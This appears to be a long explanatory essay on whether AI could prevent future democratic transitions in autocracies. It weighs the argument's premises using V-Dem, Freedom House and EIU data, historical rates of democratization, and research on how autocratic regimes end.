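# Would AI end the prospect of democracy for people living under autocracy?

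## The argument and its terms

Most people in the world live under governments that they cannot vote out of office. Many such governments have given way to democracy over the past two centuries, so people living under one have had some reason to hope that it would end, if not in time for them, then for their children. Artificial intelligence (AI) may weaken that hope. It gives rulers cheap surveillance, automated censorship and, perhaps soon, machines to replace police and soldiers who might disobey. Much of the worry about AI and dictatorship concerns what these tools do to dissidents now. According to a separate argument, the main harm is that AI will prevent future transitions to democracy that would otherwise have happened.

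Portugal, for example, moved from autocracy to democracy in the 1970s. A military coup had ended its first republic in 1926, and from 1932 António de Oliveira Salazar governed as prime minister with one official party, press censorship and a political police. After a stroke disabled him in 1968, his successor, Marcelo Caetano, kept the system in place. It fell on 25 April 1974, when junior officers tired of colonial wars in Africa seized Lisbon and soldiers sent to stop them refused to fire. A year later, about nine in ten registered voters turned out to elect an assembly that would write a new constitution.

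If Portugal's dictatorship had never fallen, the Portuguese would still have motorways and television, and probably considerable economic growth, since the economy grew fast in the regime's last decade. But they would lack the power to dismiss their government, and the freedom to speak and organise that makes that power real. By now, almost nobody in the country would remember living any other way.

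### Regimes and transitions

A democracy is a regime with free and fair multiparty elections and the freedoms these require, such as a press that can criticise the government. A liberal democracy also has courts and a legislature that constrain the executive. Any regime without free and fair elections is an autocracy. Electoral autocracies, such as Russia, hold multiparty elections that are not free and fair. Closed autocracies, such as China, hold no multiparty elections for the chief executive.

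Totalitarian states are a small, extreme group of autocracies. 80,000 Hours, a non-profit that gives advice on careers tackling global problems, says they are distinguished by the complete, enforced subservience of the population to the state. Most autocratic governments today demand much less, but the argument about lost democracy also applies to them.

A democratic transition is a country's change from autocracy to democracy. It takes more than the fall of a ruler. American forces removed Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro, in January 2026, yet half a year later an article in Fortune (2026) was still discussing whether regime insiders would use the opening to gain influence for themselves. Easing political restrictions is not enough either. In Portugal, Caetano let some exiles come home and allowed opposition candidates to stand in 1969, but the official party won every seat.

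Autocratization is any substantial move away from democracy, including one in which an autocracy becomes harsher. Entrenchment means that an existing autocratic regime becomes harder to remove or reform, whether or not it treats people worse. Dario Amodei, who heads the AI company Anthropic, groups three dangers together when he warns that AI could "enable, entrench, or expand autocracy" (*The Adolescence of Technology*). Enabling autocracy means helping someone overthrow a democracy, and expanding it means helping an autocracy dominate other countries. Of the three, only entrenchment concerns people who already live under autocracy.

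Foreclosed democratization is the loss of democratic transitions that would have happened without AI. Entrenchment may lead to this loss, but not in a regime that was never going to democratize.

### Four premises

The argument needs four claims.

1. Most people live under autocratic governments. (See "How many people live under autocracy".)
2. Without AI, many of these governments would in time have given way to democracy. (See "How often autocracies have become democracies"; "A calculation of what would be lost" turns the record into numbers of people.)
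3. AI lowers the chance that they will. (See "Theories of why rulers concede democracy, and what AI changes", "Could an autocracy become permanent?", "Statistical studies of AI, protest and democratization" and "Mass protest in heavily monitored states, 2022 to 2026".)
4. The loss of these transitions outweighs the other harms of entrenchment, such as harsher repression now. (See "Is lost democratization the greatest harm?")

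If all four are true, the main harm of AI that keeps today's autocrats in power is that their subjects, and their subjects' descendants, will not get democracy.

The size of the loss is roughly the number of people affected, times the drop in their chance of democracy, times the years of democracy they miss. The first of these is the easiest to check. The V-Dem Institute, a research group at the University of Gothenburg that grades the world's political systems, puts the share of people under autocracy at 74 percent in its 2026 report, according to Garden News' *Global democracy returns to 1978 levels as autocratization accelerates*. But the loss is close to zero if any one of the three terms is, so even with this many people under autocracy, the loss is large only if a fair number of these regimes were going to democratize.

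Whether AI lowers the chance of democracy depends on its net effect. 80,000 Hours' *Why Orwell would hate AI* recounts that totalitarian regimes have tended to end through internal resistance, war or trouble over the succession. Portugal's milder dictatorship faced all three within six years. A dying ruler left a less commanding successor, the African wars wore out the army, and the army turned on the government. AI could help a regime with each of these problems. Amodei stresses that autocrats today need people to carry out their orders, and that there are limits to what people will do. Portugal's regime reached such a limit when soldiers in Lisbon refused to fire.

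Against this argument, the Peace Research Institute Oslo's *AI is neither the autocrat’s silver bullet nor democracy’s death sentence* points out that China's people are the most digitally monitored in the world and still take to the streets. 80,000 Hours grants that new technology may help resistance movements share information. The argument can still hold if AI helps rulers more than it helps their opponents.

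The claim that losing the prospect of democracy outweighs the other harms is partly a moral one, so more data will not settle it. One argument for the claim is that democracy is one of the main ways people correct the other harms their government does to them. *Liberalism Forever* (Goldstein and Salib, 2026) includes the correction of policy errors among the standard arguments for democratic institutions. A population that loses its prospect of democracy therefore also loses a remedy for repression. An argument against the claim is that a prisoner's suffering is certain and present, while a lost transition to democracy is uncertain and may be decades away.

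One of the two harms can also lessen as the other grows. A ruler who is sure of staying in power has less reason to censor or torture. 80,000 Hours' *Extreme power concentration* raises this possibility but doesn't treat it as very reassuring. In a country where that happened, the government might release prisoners while the last realistic chance of a free election disappeared, and someone who measured only repression would record an improvement.

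### A counterfactual harm

Foreclosed democratization is a counterfactual harm, meaning that people are worse off than they would have been if something had not happened. Most harms involve this comparison, but usually there is also an identifiable event. A transition that fails to occur has no date or named victim, as an arrest does. People living under an entrenched autocracy have the same rights on any given day as they had the day before, and they do not lose the vote because they never had it.

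The size of the harm therefore depends on whether and when democracy would arrive with AI and without it. Suppose that a modern surveillance system had exposed the Portuguese officers' plot early in 1974. If other officers had succeeded in 1976, about nine million people would have lost two years of democracy. If the system had exposed every later plot too, the Portuguese would have lost more than half a century of democracy by now, and the loss would still be growing. If the 1974 plot would have failed anyway and no better chance would have followed, the system would not have deprived them of any democracy, though it might have harmed them in other ways. Daily life in Lisbon in the summer of 1974 might have looked the same in all three cases.

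For this reason, one country's history can hardly show the loss. A fall in the rate of democratic transitions across many countries might show it, but causes other than AI could also explain the fall. Democracy was declining before rulers had much AI to use, and V-Dem now counts 44 countries as autocratizing, Garden News reports. The right comparison is with what would have happened without AI, which may well have been fewer transitions than in the late twentieth century. Using the best decades of democratization as the baseline would attribute to AI losses that would have happened anyway.

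Protest raises the same difficulty on a smaller scale. Researchers can count the demonstrations that take place in a monitored city, but not the ones that people decided not to hold, and PRIO accepts that surveillance may be suppressing some dissent. Continuing protest is good evidence that control is incomplete, but weaker evidence that it has no effect.

Comparing a lasting dictatorship with the democracy that would have replaced it becomes stranger over several generations, because the two would soon contain different people. Small changes in history alter who meets whom, and so who is born. If Portugal's dictatorship had lasted, a woman born under it in 2050 could not say that she would have been freer without it, because without it she would probably not have existed. The philosopher Derek Parfit named this the non-identity problem, and he concluded that one outcome can be worse than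 another without being worse for anyone in particular. Anyone who counts the loss to distant generations has to accept something like his conclusion. For people alive today, it is enough to compare their lives under dictatorship with the lives they would have had under democracy.

### How long the loss lasts

"AI will stop democratization" can mean several things, some far worse than others. Two rates help distinguish them. The transition rate is the yearly probability that an autocracy becomes a democracy, and the breakdown rate is the yearly probability that a democracy becomes an autocracy.

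In a delay, AI lowers the transition rate but leaves it above zero, so autocracies still become democracies, but later. If Portugal had become a democracy in 1994 instead of 1974, those who died in the meantime would never have cast a free vote, and everyone else would have lost twenty years of democracy.

In a frozen regime map, both rates fall to zero and every country keeps the type of regime it has. Portugal stays a dictatorship and Sweden stays a democracy. People under autocracy lose any chance of a transition to democracy. People in democracies benefit because their governments can no longer collapse into autocracy, and any tally of the effects has to include that gain.

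In a one-way loss, the transition rate from autocracy to democracy falls to zero while democracies go on breaking down, so each breakdown is final and the number of democracies can only shrink. The political scientist Ian Bremmer suggests in a Nepali Times column that AI may make closed political systems more stable than open ones, which could produce such a loss. But a closed system could still fall even if it were more stable than an open one.

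Lock-in is a state of affairs that no likely event would reverse for centuries or longer. *Here Are The Pathways*, a post on the forum LessWrong by a researcher at Formation Research, uses the word in much the same sense and describes the definition as a bit vague. A frozen map isn't necessarily locked in, since it could last sixty years and then change after a war, or after a new generation of rulers lost faith in the system. Lock-in can also happen without a frozen map, because one country could be locked in while others kept changing.

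Most of the available evidence is about whether AI would delay democracy. If a study found that protests became rarer where the police bought facial recognition, that would be a reason to expect fewer transitions in the coming years, but it would be almost no help in predicting the year 2300. Claims about lock-in depend on what much more capable machines could do for a ruler, and the record of past regimes cannot confirm them.

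### Where the argument comes from

The parts of the argument come from two main sources. Since the 1980s, political scientists have studied how countries leave autocracy, sorting transitions by their speed and by whether rulers or their opponents began them. In *Tearing at the Seams*, von Knebel (2026) draws on that research to ask what automation would do to democracy. He writes mostly about the decline of existing democracies, but one of his five reasons for concern is that AI may widen economic inequality and so make further democratization less likely.

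The argument's other source is writing about the very long term. The economist Bryan Caplan sketched the danger of a stable totalitarian world order on Econlib (2005) and developed it in a book chapter, *The totalitarian threat* (2008). The philosopher William MacAskill has since argued that institutions enforced by advanced AI could also lock in the future's course, in a paper summarised in Forethought's *The trajectory of the future could soon get set in stone*. The 80,000 Hours profile of stable totalitarianism includes the central idea of the present argument, that such a regime would end any hope of the situation improving. But the profile is about a state that dominates much of the world, and it puts the probability below 1 percent.

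Foreclosed democratization requires only that each existing autocracy stay in power at home. It does not require conquest or a world government. Amodei describes something close to this when he imagines several autocratic powers that cannot defeat one another, each ruling a population that would find it very hard to overthrow its government.

Goldstein and Salib think that writers on lock-in are too pessimistic because they overlook how markets and democratic government have steered societies through earlier upheavals, such as the Industrial Revolution. Their argument is more reassuring to people who already have these institutions than to someone in a closed autocracy, who wonders whether her country will ever get them.

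No single work appears to set out and defend all four premises, so the argument has to be assembled from these parts. The closest to a complete statement is a short passage in an online reference work, EA Crux Project's *Authoritarian Takeover*. It describes a concern that AI, beyond the abuses it makes possible today, could close the routes by which countries have become free. The passage presents this concern alongside the number of people living under autocracy. It is more a starting point for research than an authority, and it leaves open how many countries would otherwise have taken those routes.

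## How many people live under autocracy

The figure of 74 percent comes from many small judgments about individual countries. V-Dem collects them from scholars and other experts, most of whom are citizens or residents of the country they rate. The experts answer narrow questions, such as how far the government censors the media, rather than deciding whether the country is a democracy. They answer by choosing from a short scale with a written description for each score. For example, when they rate whether a national election was free and fair, 0 means that the official result had little or nothing to do with the will of the people, and 4 means that any faults were minor and largely unintentional.

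Five to ten experts usually answer each question for a given country and year, and they often disagree. A statistical model combines their answers. It allows for some experts being stricter than others, and gives less weight to those whose ratings run in the opposite direction to their colleagues' (Knutsen, Marquardt and colleagues, 2024, *Conceptual and Measurement Issues in Assessing Democratic Backsliding*). More disagreement generally widens the margin of uncertainty around the result.

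V-Dem uses these estimates to calculate an index of electoral democracy that runs from 0 to 1. Its five parts are the share of citizens with the right to vote, whether officials are elected, freedom of association, freedom of expression, and clean elections. The first two are largely matters of record, and the other three depend on the experts' judgments. V-Dem combines the five parts once by adding and once by multiplying, then averages the two results. Adding lets a high score in one part make up for a low score in another, while multiplying pulls the result down if any part scores very low.

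A separate rule, called Regimes of the World, then sorts countries into closed autocracies, electoral autocracies, electoral democracies and liberal democracies. An electoral democracy meets the standard for elections and the freedoms around them, but has weaker checks on the executive or weaker legal protection of civil liberties than a liberal democracy. The political scientist Anna Lührmann and colleagues published the rule in 2018. V-Dem's steering committee endorses the main indices but not this classification, which the headline counts depend on.

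### The count at the end of 2025

*Democracy Report 2026* (Nord, Altman and colleagues, 2026) counts 92 autocracies and 87 democracies. About 6 billion people, or 74 percent of the world's population, live in autocracies, up from 50 percent in 2005.

Autocracies are home to 74 percent of the world's people, with 46 percent (3.8 billion) in electoral autocracies and 28 percent (2.3 billion) in closed autocracies. More people now live in closed autocracies than in all democracies combined. The share living in liberal democracies has fallen to 7 percent, largely because the United States dropped from a liberal to an electoral democracy in 2025. That change doesn't affect the 74 percent figure, since both categories are democracies.

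Some countries are so close to the line between democracy and autocracy that the experts' disagreement leaves their classification in doubt. Nord and colleagues call this the grey zone. They count 13 of these countries as democracies, including Nigeria, Kenya and Malaysia, and 8 as autocracies, including Indonesia and Mexico, but any of them could belong in the other group. The true number of democracies could therefore be anywhere from 74 to 95.

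V-Dem has rated India an electoral autocracy since 2017, according to The Wire's *Democracy Declines Globally, India Among Largest Electoral Autocracies*. India falls outside the grey zone because the margin of uncertainty around its score does not reach the line between autocracy and democracy. But Our World in Data's *The world has recently become less democratic* (2022, updated April 2026) notes that the Lexical Index, a rival dataset, still classifies India as a democracy. The grey zone covers only uncertainty within V-Dem's method, so it leaves out this disagreement between datasets, which affects how 1.4 billion people are classified.

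India accounts for 17 of the 74 percentage points, based on a world population of about 8.2 billion. If India counts as a democracy, the share of people under autocracy falls to about 57 percent. If Indonesia, with 274 million people, also counts as one, the share falls to about 54 percent, and adding Mexico, with 127 million, lowers it to about 52 percent. An error in the other direction would change the share less, because counting Nigeria, the largest of the doubtful democracies, as an autocracy would add only about 3 points.

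India and Indonesia also account for roughly 20 of the 24 points of the rise since 2005. V-Dem rated both as democracies then and has since reclassified them as autocracies.

Nord and colleagues defend weighting the count by population because gains in small countries do not make up for losses in large ones. For the present argument they are right, since the harm in question falls on people. The drawback is that the count depends heavily on two or three countries, so a single disputed judgment about India matters more than the judgments about dozens of smaller states.

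### Two other indices

Freedom House, an American non-profit, uses a simpler method without a statistical model. *Freedom in the World 2026* (2026) gives 195 countries and 13 territories 0 to 4 points on each of 25 indicators, for up to 40 points for political rights and 60 for civil liberties. The two totals count equally in deciding whether a country is Free, Partly Free or Not Free. Analysts propose the scores, and outside advisers and staff review them until they reach a consensus.

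*It's a free country — for 21 percent of the world* (2026), written by Freedom House staff and published in HeraldNet in March 2026, reports that 21 percent of people live in Free countries, down from 46 percent in 2005. The other 79 percent do not all live under autocracy, because Partly Free countries have at least some democratic institutions alongside weak protection for rights, and V-Dem counts several of them, such as Kenya, as democracies. India is Partly Free, with 62 points out of 100. Freedom House moved it down from Free in 2020, and that decision again accounts for most of the fall in the share of people living in Free countries.

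The Economist Intelligence Unit (EIU), the research arm of The Economist Group, is more favourable to India. Its *Democracy Index 2025* (2026) gives India 6.96 out of 10, making it a "flawed democracy", the second-highest of four categories. Indonesia is in the same category. It scored 6.44 for 2024 (Girsang, 2025, in *EIU research*) and is not among the seven countries that changed category for 2025. EIU puts 39.2 percent of the world's people under authoritarian regimes and 15.7 percent under "hybrid regimes", the category between authoritarian regimes and flawed democracies, for a total of 55 percent.

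These population shares may be slightly out of date. EIU says 6.6 percent of people live in full democracies, the same figure Democracy Without Borders quoted from the previous edition, although EIU has since moved France into that category. Correcting for this year's changes would probably lower the 55 percent by about a point.

| Way of counting, end of 2025 | Share of the world's people |
|---|---|
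| V-Dem, all autocracies | 74% |
| V-Dem, with India as a democracy | about 57% |
| V-Dem, with India and Indonesia as democracies | about 54% |
| V-Dem, with India, Indonesia and Mexico as democracies | about 52% |
| EIU, hybrid and authoritarian regimes | 55% |
| EIU, authoritarian regimes only | 39% |
| Freedom House, Partly Free and Not Free | 79% |

The indices differ partly because they measure different things. V-Dem classifies a country as an autocracy if it falls below a minimum standard for elections and the freedoms around them, whatever its other strengths. EIU also scores political participation and political culture, so high scores on those can partly offset low scores on civil liberties. The indices also divide countries at different points. V-Dem draws a single line between democracy and autocracy, while Freedom House and EIU each have a middle category that readers can count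 as either.

EIU's 55 percent is close to V-Dem's figure when India and Indonesia are counted as democracies, but this is partly coincidence, because differences over other countries partly offset each other. EIU rates Thailand, Singapore and the Philippines as flawed democracies, while V-Dem rates them as electoral autocracies. EIU rates Kenya and Nepal as hybrid regimes, while V-Dem rates them as democracies.

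A narrow majority of people therefore live under autocracy even if India, Indonesia and Mexico all count as democracies, but only if EIU's hybrid regimes count as autocracies. If they don't, 39 percent of the world's people, more than 3 billion, still live under authoritarian regimes, which is enough for the rest of the argument to matter.

### The dispute over expert judgment

All three indices rely on people's opinions, which could all be wrong in the same direction. *Measuring Democratic Backsliding* (Little and Meng, 2024) points out that V-Dem's model assumes each expert's standards stay constant over time. If years of news about democratic decline made all the experts stricter, scores would fall even in countries where nothing had changed.

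Little and Meng therefore looked for measures that need less judgment. They found that ruling parties had lost elections at about the same rate since the late 1990s. Leaders reached a term limit 234 times between 2000 and 2018. They tried to evade it 60 times and succeeded 34 times, with no clear trend. Governments had jailed more journalists, but killings of journalists had fallen since about 2008. Little and Meng also combined twelve measures, most of them about elections, into one index. In 2020 the index was almost as high as it had ever been, while the average scores from V-Dem and Freedom House had fallen modestly.

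Knutsen and colleagues, who work on V-Dem, replied by testing whether its experts had grown gloomier. V-Dem lets experts revise their old scores, so gloomier experts should have marked down some earlier years as well. Fewer than 1.4 percent changed any of the scores in question from 2019 onwards, and their changes did not tend to be more pessimistic. Shared pessimism should also have lowered scores in almost every country, yet between 2012 and 2022 only 32 countries clearly declined, while 11 improved and more than 100 showed no significant change.

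They also argued that Little and Meng's measures are too easy to score well on. A country can do well on most of them by letting several parties compete and win seats, and today's autocrats have learned to avoid the blatant abuses that such measures detect. For example, they may not need to ban the opposition if they control the television stations.

The reply does not remove the doubt entirely. Few people revisit work they finished years ago, so an expert could judge the present more harshly without revising older ratings. Knutsen and colleagues accept that the model probably could not correct for all of a country's experts becoming stricter together. But the objective measures have an equally serious gap, because courts and newspapers could grow weaker while ruling parties lost elections as often as before. Little and Meng later wrote, in *What We Do and Do Not Know about Democratic Backsliding*,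 that they had wanted to provoke a debate about measurement rather than settle how democracy had changed.

Most of this dispute is about the trend, but the first premise is about how many people live under autocracy now. Stricter experts could have changed India's rating but not China's, because anyone can check that China holds no multiparty elections for its leadership. Our World in Data traces India's reclassification to lower scores for the independence of the election authority, the fairness of elections and especially free expression, the media and civil society. V-Dem relies most on judgment for questions like these. The figure of 28 percent of people in closed autocracies is therefore more reliable than the 46 percent in electoral autocracies.

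### Distance from a transition

India and China have about 1.4 billion people each, together nearly half of the 6 billion, but India is closer to democracy. In 2024 its governing party lost its majority in parliament and had to form a coalition. No election could force the Chinese Communist Party to do the same. Where a ruler can lose an election, one vote may be enough to begin a transition, because the opposition parties and the election date already exist. In a closed autocracy, people first have to win the right to hold such a vote.

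AI cannot reduce a population's chance of democracy by more than that chance was to begin with. Over the next ten years, Indians may have more of that chance to lose than people in China, although China's government is much harsher. Over a century, the comparison could be different.

Regime type is only a rough guide to how close a country is to a democratic transition. Russia is an electoral autocracy like India, but its president faces no serious risk of losing an election. V-Dem reclassified Bangladesh as a closed autocracy for 2025, when it was under an interim government that had taken over after the 2024 uprising, but an election was planned for 2026. Bangladesh was probably closer to a transition in 2025 than Russia was.

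Countries between democracy and autocracy are also at risk of becoming less free. Of the 59 countries that Freedom House rated Partly Free in 2005, 19 have become Not Free and 9 have become Free. Of the countries rated Not Free that year, 71 percent have stayed Not Free.

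## How often autocracies have become democracies

The second premise is that, without AI, many of today's autocracies would eventually have become democracies. Nobody can observe that future, but the historical record gives a rough rate for such transitions and some idea of how they happened.

### Waves and reverse waves

Transitions to democracy tend to cluster in time. The political scientist Samuel Huntington called these clusters waves in *Democracy's Third Wave* (1991). *Reassessing the Three Waves of Democratization* (Doorenspleet 2000) reports his definition of a wave as a group of transitions to democracy, within a given period, that significantly outnumber the transitions in the opposite direction.

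*Democracy's Third Wave* dates the first wave of democratization from the 1820s, when the United States gave the vote to a large share of its men, to 1926, by which time there were some 29 democracies. A reverse wave began with Mussolini's rise to power in Italy in 1922 and left only 12 democracies by 1942. The Allied victory in the Second World War set off a second wave, which peaked at 36 democracies in 1962. A second reverse wave, between 1960 and 1975, reduced the number to 30.

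The third wave of democratization began with Portugal in 1974. The National Endowment for Democracy's *JoD at 25 Years* quotes Huntington's estimate that at least 30 countries became democracies between then and 1990. *The Tide Underneath the 'Third Wave'* (Rowen, 1995) gives Huntington's count of democracies in 1990 as 59. After each of the two reverse waves, when democracies reverted to autocracy, more democracies remained than had existed before the preceding wave of democratization.

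The waves look different when democracies are counted as a share of the world's countries. On Huntington's figures, 45 percent of countries were democracies in both 1922 and 1990, although the number of democracies had doubled. Dozens of colonies had become independent in the meantime, many of them as autocracies. These new states also make the second reverse wave look deeper, since the number of democracies fell by a sixth but their share of all countries fell by more than a fifth.

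Waves may not need a special cause either. Randahl (2025), in *Inexorable Force or Dying Wave?*, simulated the political history of every independent country, month by month, from 1789 to 2023. In his model, a country sometimes has a coup or another change of regime, after which its democracy score is more likely to jump. Such changes can spread to its neighbours and beyond. The rules never change, and the model includes no economy or technology. Randahl ran it 1,000 times. The runs produced about as many waves as history did, and a decline as large as the recent one was rare but not implausible.

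Chance and imitation could therefore have produced the waves without any change in what makes countries democratic. The evidence is fairly weak, because Randahl's tests only failed to find a difference between the simulated and real changes, and the match was worse over longer intervals.

He also ran the model forward to 2100, which gives a rough forecast for a world in which AI makes no difference. In the median run, the average level of democracy does not pass its 2011 peak until 2055, and in 34 percent of runs it never does. Only 45 percent of runs end with more democracy in 2100 than in 2023. But people under autocracy can still hope for a transition even if the average stays flat, because many autocracies can become democracies while democracies elsewhere break down.

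### Yearly rates

Dividing the number of transitions by the number of years countries spent under autocracy gives an estimate of the transition rate. *Episodes of liberalization in autocracies* (Wilson, Medzihorsky and colleagues, 2022) provides both numbers for 1900 to 2019. It identifies 383 episodes in which an autocracy's score on V-Dem's 0-to-1 electoral democracy index rose by at least 0.1. An episode counts as a success if the country crosses the threshold for democracy and holds a democratic election whose winner takes office. Of the 383 episodes, 145 succeeded, 226 failed and 12 were still under way in 2019.

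Autocracies accumulated 13,964 country-years (one country for one year) over the same period, so the transition rate was about 1 percent a year. At that rate, an autocracy has about a 40 percent chance of becoming a democracy within fifty years.

A dataset by the political scientists Boix, Miller and Rosato, which marks each country as a democracy or not, gives nearly the same rate, but it often differs from Wilson and colleagues' dataset on which countries became democracies and when. It contains 134 transitions since 1900, according to Wilson and colleagues, but only 58 of them fall within the episodes that Wilson and colleagues count as successes. For example, Boix, Miller and Rosato date El Salvador's transition to 1984, during its civil war, while Wilson and colleagues date it to 1999.

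The figure of 1 percent is low partly because V-Dem's data include colonies. The longest successful episode, in Trinidad and Tobago, ran from 1933 to 1960, entirely under British rule. *Autocratic Breakdown and Regime Transitions* (Geddes, Wright and Frantz 2014) covers only independent countries with more than a million people, from 1946 to 2010, and counts regimes rather than countries. A regime here is the set of rules, written or not, that decides which group a country's leaders come from. Iran has had two since 1925, the Shah's monarchy and the clerical state that replaced it in 1979, with no democracy in between.

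They found 280 autocratic regimes, of which 54 were still in power in 2010. The other 226 ended over 4,587 country-years, so about 5 percent of autocratic regimes fell each year. Slightly fewer than half of those that fell were replaced by democracies, a transition rate of a little over 2 percent a year. A third dataset, by Cheibub, Gandhi and Vreeland, has 101 transitions between 1946 and 2008, which is also about 2 percent a year if it covers a similar number of autocratic country-years.

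Huntington's counts for the first part of the third wave show at least 30 transitions in 16 years among roughly 80 autocracies, which again gives a rough estimate of a little over 2 percent a year. The pace then rose sharply as communism collapsed. According to Diamond (1997), the number of electoral democracies grew by almost 20 percent in 1991 alone.

Nord and colleagues describe eight countries that became democracies after 2016: Armenia, Bolivia, Fiji, the Gambia, Honduras, Mauritius, Montenegro and Zambia. From 2017 to 2025 there were almost 90 autocracies on average, so the transition rate was at least 1 percent a year. The rate may have been higher, since Nord and colleagues do not set out to list every transition.

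Breakdown rates are harder to find, but the fall in the number of democracies gives a minimum for how many broke down. V-Dem counted 95 democracies in 2016 and 87 in 2025. If at least eight countries became democracies during those years and the total still fell by eight, at least 16 democracies broke down, or about 2 percent a year. For the two reverse waves, the table uses only the net fall in Huntington's count, so the true breakdown rates were probably higher.

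| Period | Source of the counts | Transition rate per year | Breakdown rate per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1900–2019 | Wilson and colleagues | about 1% | – |
| 1926–1942 | Huntington | – | at least 5% |
| 1946–2010 | Geddes and colleagues | a little over 2% | – |
| 1962–1975 | Huntington | – | at least 1.4% |
| 1974–1990 | Huntington | a little over 2% | – |
| 2017–2025 | Nord and colleagues | at least 1% | at least 2% |

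Each country counts equally in these rates, whatever its population. The eight countries that became democracies after 2016 have just over 50 million people in total. India, Indonesia and Mexico, which V-Dem reclassified from democracy to autocracy during the same years, have about 1.8 billion.

The rate also varies widely between regimes. Geddes and colleagues found that about 13 percent of military regimes fell each year, but only about 2 percent of monarchies. Military regimes were also the most likely to be replaced by democracies, and they have become much rarer since the 1980s. Randahl found that regimes are most likely to fall soon after they take power, and that this risk declines steadily as they age. Many of today's autocracies survived the third wave, so the historical average probably overstates their chance of becoming democracies.

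But even long-lived regimes can fall. Geddes and colleagues count 16 communist countries in 1988. Within a few years, five of them, including the Soviet Union, had ceased to exist, and Afghanistan had fallen to warlords. Of the remaining ten, five became democracies and five kept their regimes. China, which kept its regime, has more people than all the formerly communist countries that became democracies combined.

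### How autocracies end

When an autocracy falls, a new autocracy replaces it more often than not. A change of leader leads to democracy even less often. Since the Second World War, about 45 percent of leadership changes in autocracies also ended the regime, and fewer than a quarter led to democracy.

After the Cold War, the collapse of an autocracy became more likely to lead to democracy. Between 1990 and 2010, about two in three collapses of dominant-party regimes led to democracy, as did about half the collapses of personalist regimes, in which one person controls policy and appointments.

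Regimes have most often ended through coups or changes guided by their own rulers, according to *Patterns of Regime Breakdown since the French Revolution*, a study by Djuve, Knutsen and Wig of more than 2,000 regimes of all kinds between 1789 and 2016. The study also found that regimes were more likely to fall in poor countries and when economic growth was slow or negative.

Autocracies have given way to democracy far more often when they ended without coercion. Geddes and colleagues call an ending coerced if it came through a coup, an uprising, an insurgency or a foreign invasion. Fewer than one in five coerced endings led to democracy, compared with nearly three-quarters of those that came through an election or a change of rules by insiders. These figures imply that roughly three-quarters of all transitions to democracy came without coercion. This does not prove that peaceful methods work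 better, because the regimes that agreed to an election may already have been readier for democracy.

Portugal's transition was one of the exceptions, since it began with a coup. Randahl points out that it could have ended differently, because factions on both the left and the right of the army later attempted coups. In Egypt, by contrast, the army removed Hosni Mubarak in 2011 after mass protests and allowed a democratically elected government to take over, but overthrew that government in 2013.

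Rulers sometimes give up power peacefully because they expect to be safe afterwards. Among dictators who lost power along with their regimes, 60 percent escaped exile, prison and violent death if democracy followed, compared with 27 percent if another autocracy followed. Personalist rulers have less reason to negotiate, since only 36 percent of them escaped these outcomes even when democracy followed. Coercion ended more than 80 percent of personalist regimes, but fewer than half of military ones.

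**Mass protest.** Geddes and colleagues found that uprisings lead to democracy less often than opposition election victories do. But an uprising may be the only option where the regime has prevented opposition parties from organising. In *The Future of Nonviolent Resistance*, the political scientist Erica Chenoweth reported that nonviolent campaigns to overthrow a government or win independence succeeded about 65 percent of the time in the 1990s, but less than 34 percent after 2010. Success here means that the campaign achieved its aim, which did not always bring democracy. Armed campaigns did much worse. Chenoweth's explanations for the decline in nonviolent campaigns' success include smarter repression, smaller crowds, and too much reliance on street demonstrations rather than strikes and other forms of non-cooperation.

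**Foreign defeat.** Geddes and colleagues identify only three autocracies that collapsed because of foreign occupation between 1946 and 2010: the Dominican Republic in 1965, Afghanistan in 2001 and Iraq in 2003. The count excludes cases in which foreign troops helped a domestic opposition. War can also weaken a regime without an invasion, as Portugal's wars in Africa did.

**The ruler's death.** The political scientists Andrea Kendall-Taylor and Erica Frantz studied the 79 dictators who died in office between 1946 and 2014. The regime survived in 92 percent of cases, so a dictator's death usually led to rule by another dictator. Salazar's system also outlasted him.

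Many of these autocracies ended because a ruler made a mistake. In *Democracy by Mistake*, the political scientist Daniel Treisman examined democratizations since 1800 and concluded that rulers deliberately chose to share or give up power in at most a third of them. In about two-thirds, rulers were trying to keep power and made errors that weakened them. Some called an election or started a war, and lost. Others ignored unrest until it was too late, began limited reforms that got out of hand, or picked a successor who turned out to favour democracy.

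It is easier to call a decision a mistake in hindsight, because a reform that would have looked shrewd if it had worked looks foolish after the regime has fallen. But if Treisman is even roughly right, many transitions depended on rulers misjudging their position. The second premise then rests on the assumption that autocrats would have kept making such mistakes.

### Who is democratizing now

The number of democratizing countries fell from 27 in 2005 to 18 at the end of 2025, while the number of autocratizing countries rose from 12 to 44. Nord and colleagues count a country as democratizing if its score on the electoral democracy index has risen by more than 0.1 and the rise has not ended. A slow rise may take several years to qualify, so the figure of 18 for 2025 could still be revised up.

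Eight of the 18 democratizing countries were already democracies when their scores began to rise, so they were not leaving autocracy. Brazil and Poland, for example, were recovering from declines that had not ended their democracies.

The other ten began as autocracies, and seven of them are now democracies: Bolivia, Fiji, the Gambia, Mauritius, Montenegro, the Seychelles and Timor-Leste. Benin and Thailand are still autocracies, and Zambia became a democracy but no longer is one. These ten cases are the basis for Nord and colleagues' statement that autocracies which start to democratize succeed 70 percent of the time.

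The rate of seven out of ten covers only ongoing episodes, which tends to favour successes. An attempt that collapses leaves the list of democratizing countries, and if the country then becomes more repressive, it may join the list of autocratizing ones. Myanmar is on that list now, after a coup ended a decade of reform. A success can stay on the democratizing list for as long as the country's score keeps improving, and Timor-Leste has been on it since the 1999 referendum that ended Indonesian rule. Successes can also leave the list, as Honduras did this year.

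Wilson and colleagues avoid this problem by counting every episode since 1900, including those that ended. Of the 371 with a known outcome, 39 percent succeeded. Most episodes succeeded in the first wave and early in the third, while most in the second failed. Since about the end of the Cold War, roughly half have succeeded. An even chance is therefore a more realistic estimate than 70 percent for an autocracy that starts to open up today.

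Wilson and colleagues found that several familiar factors helped predict whether an autocracy that had begun to open would become a democracy, but none of them explained when an opening would begin, so it is difficult to say which of today's closed autocracies might open next.

Of the 44 autocratizing countries, 28 were democracies when their decline began, and 15 of those have become autocracies. Eight of the 13 that are still democracies joined the list only this year or last, so it is too early to know whether they will remain democracies.

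### Whether the decline began before AI

Most of the fall in democratization happened before AI could have caused it. Face recognition became accurate enough for mass surveillance only in the mid-2010s. The number of democratizing countries peaked at 73 in 1992, then fell to 27 by 2005 and 18 in 2012. Diamond warned in 1997 that the number of electoral democracies had almost stopped growing.

The number of democratizing countries has stayed at around 18 to 20 since 2012. If AI has suppressed transitions so far, it has done so by preventing a recovery, but it is hard to tell whether a recovery would have happened without AI.

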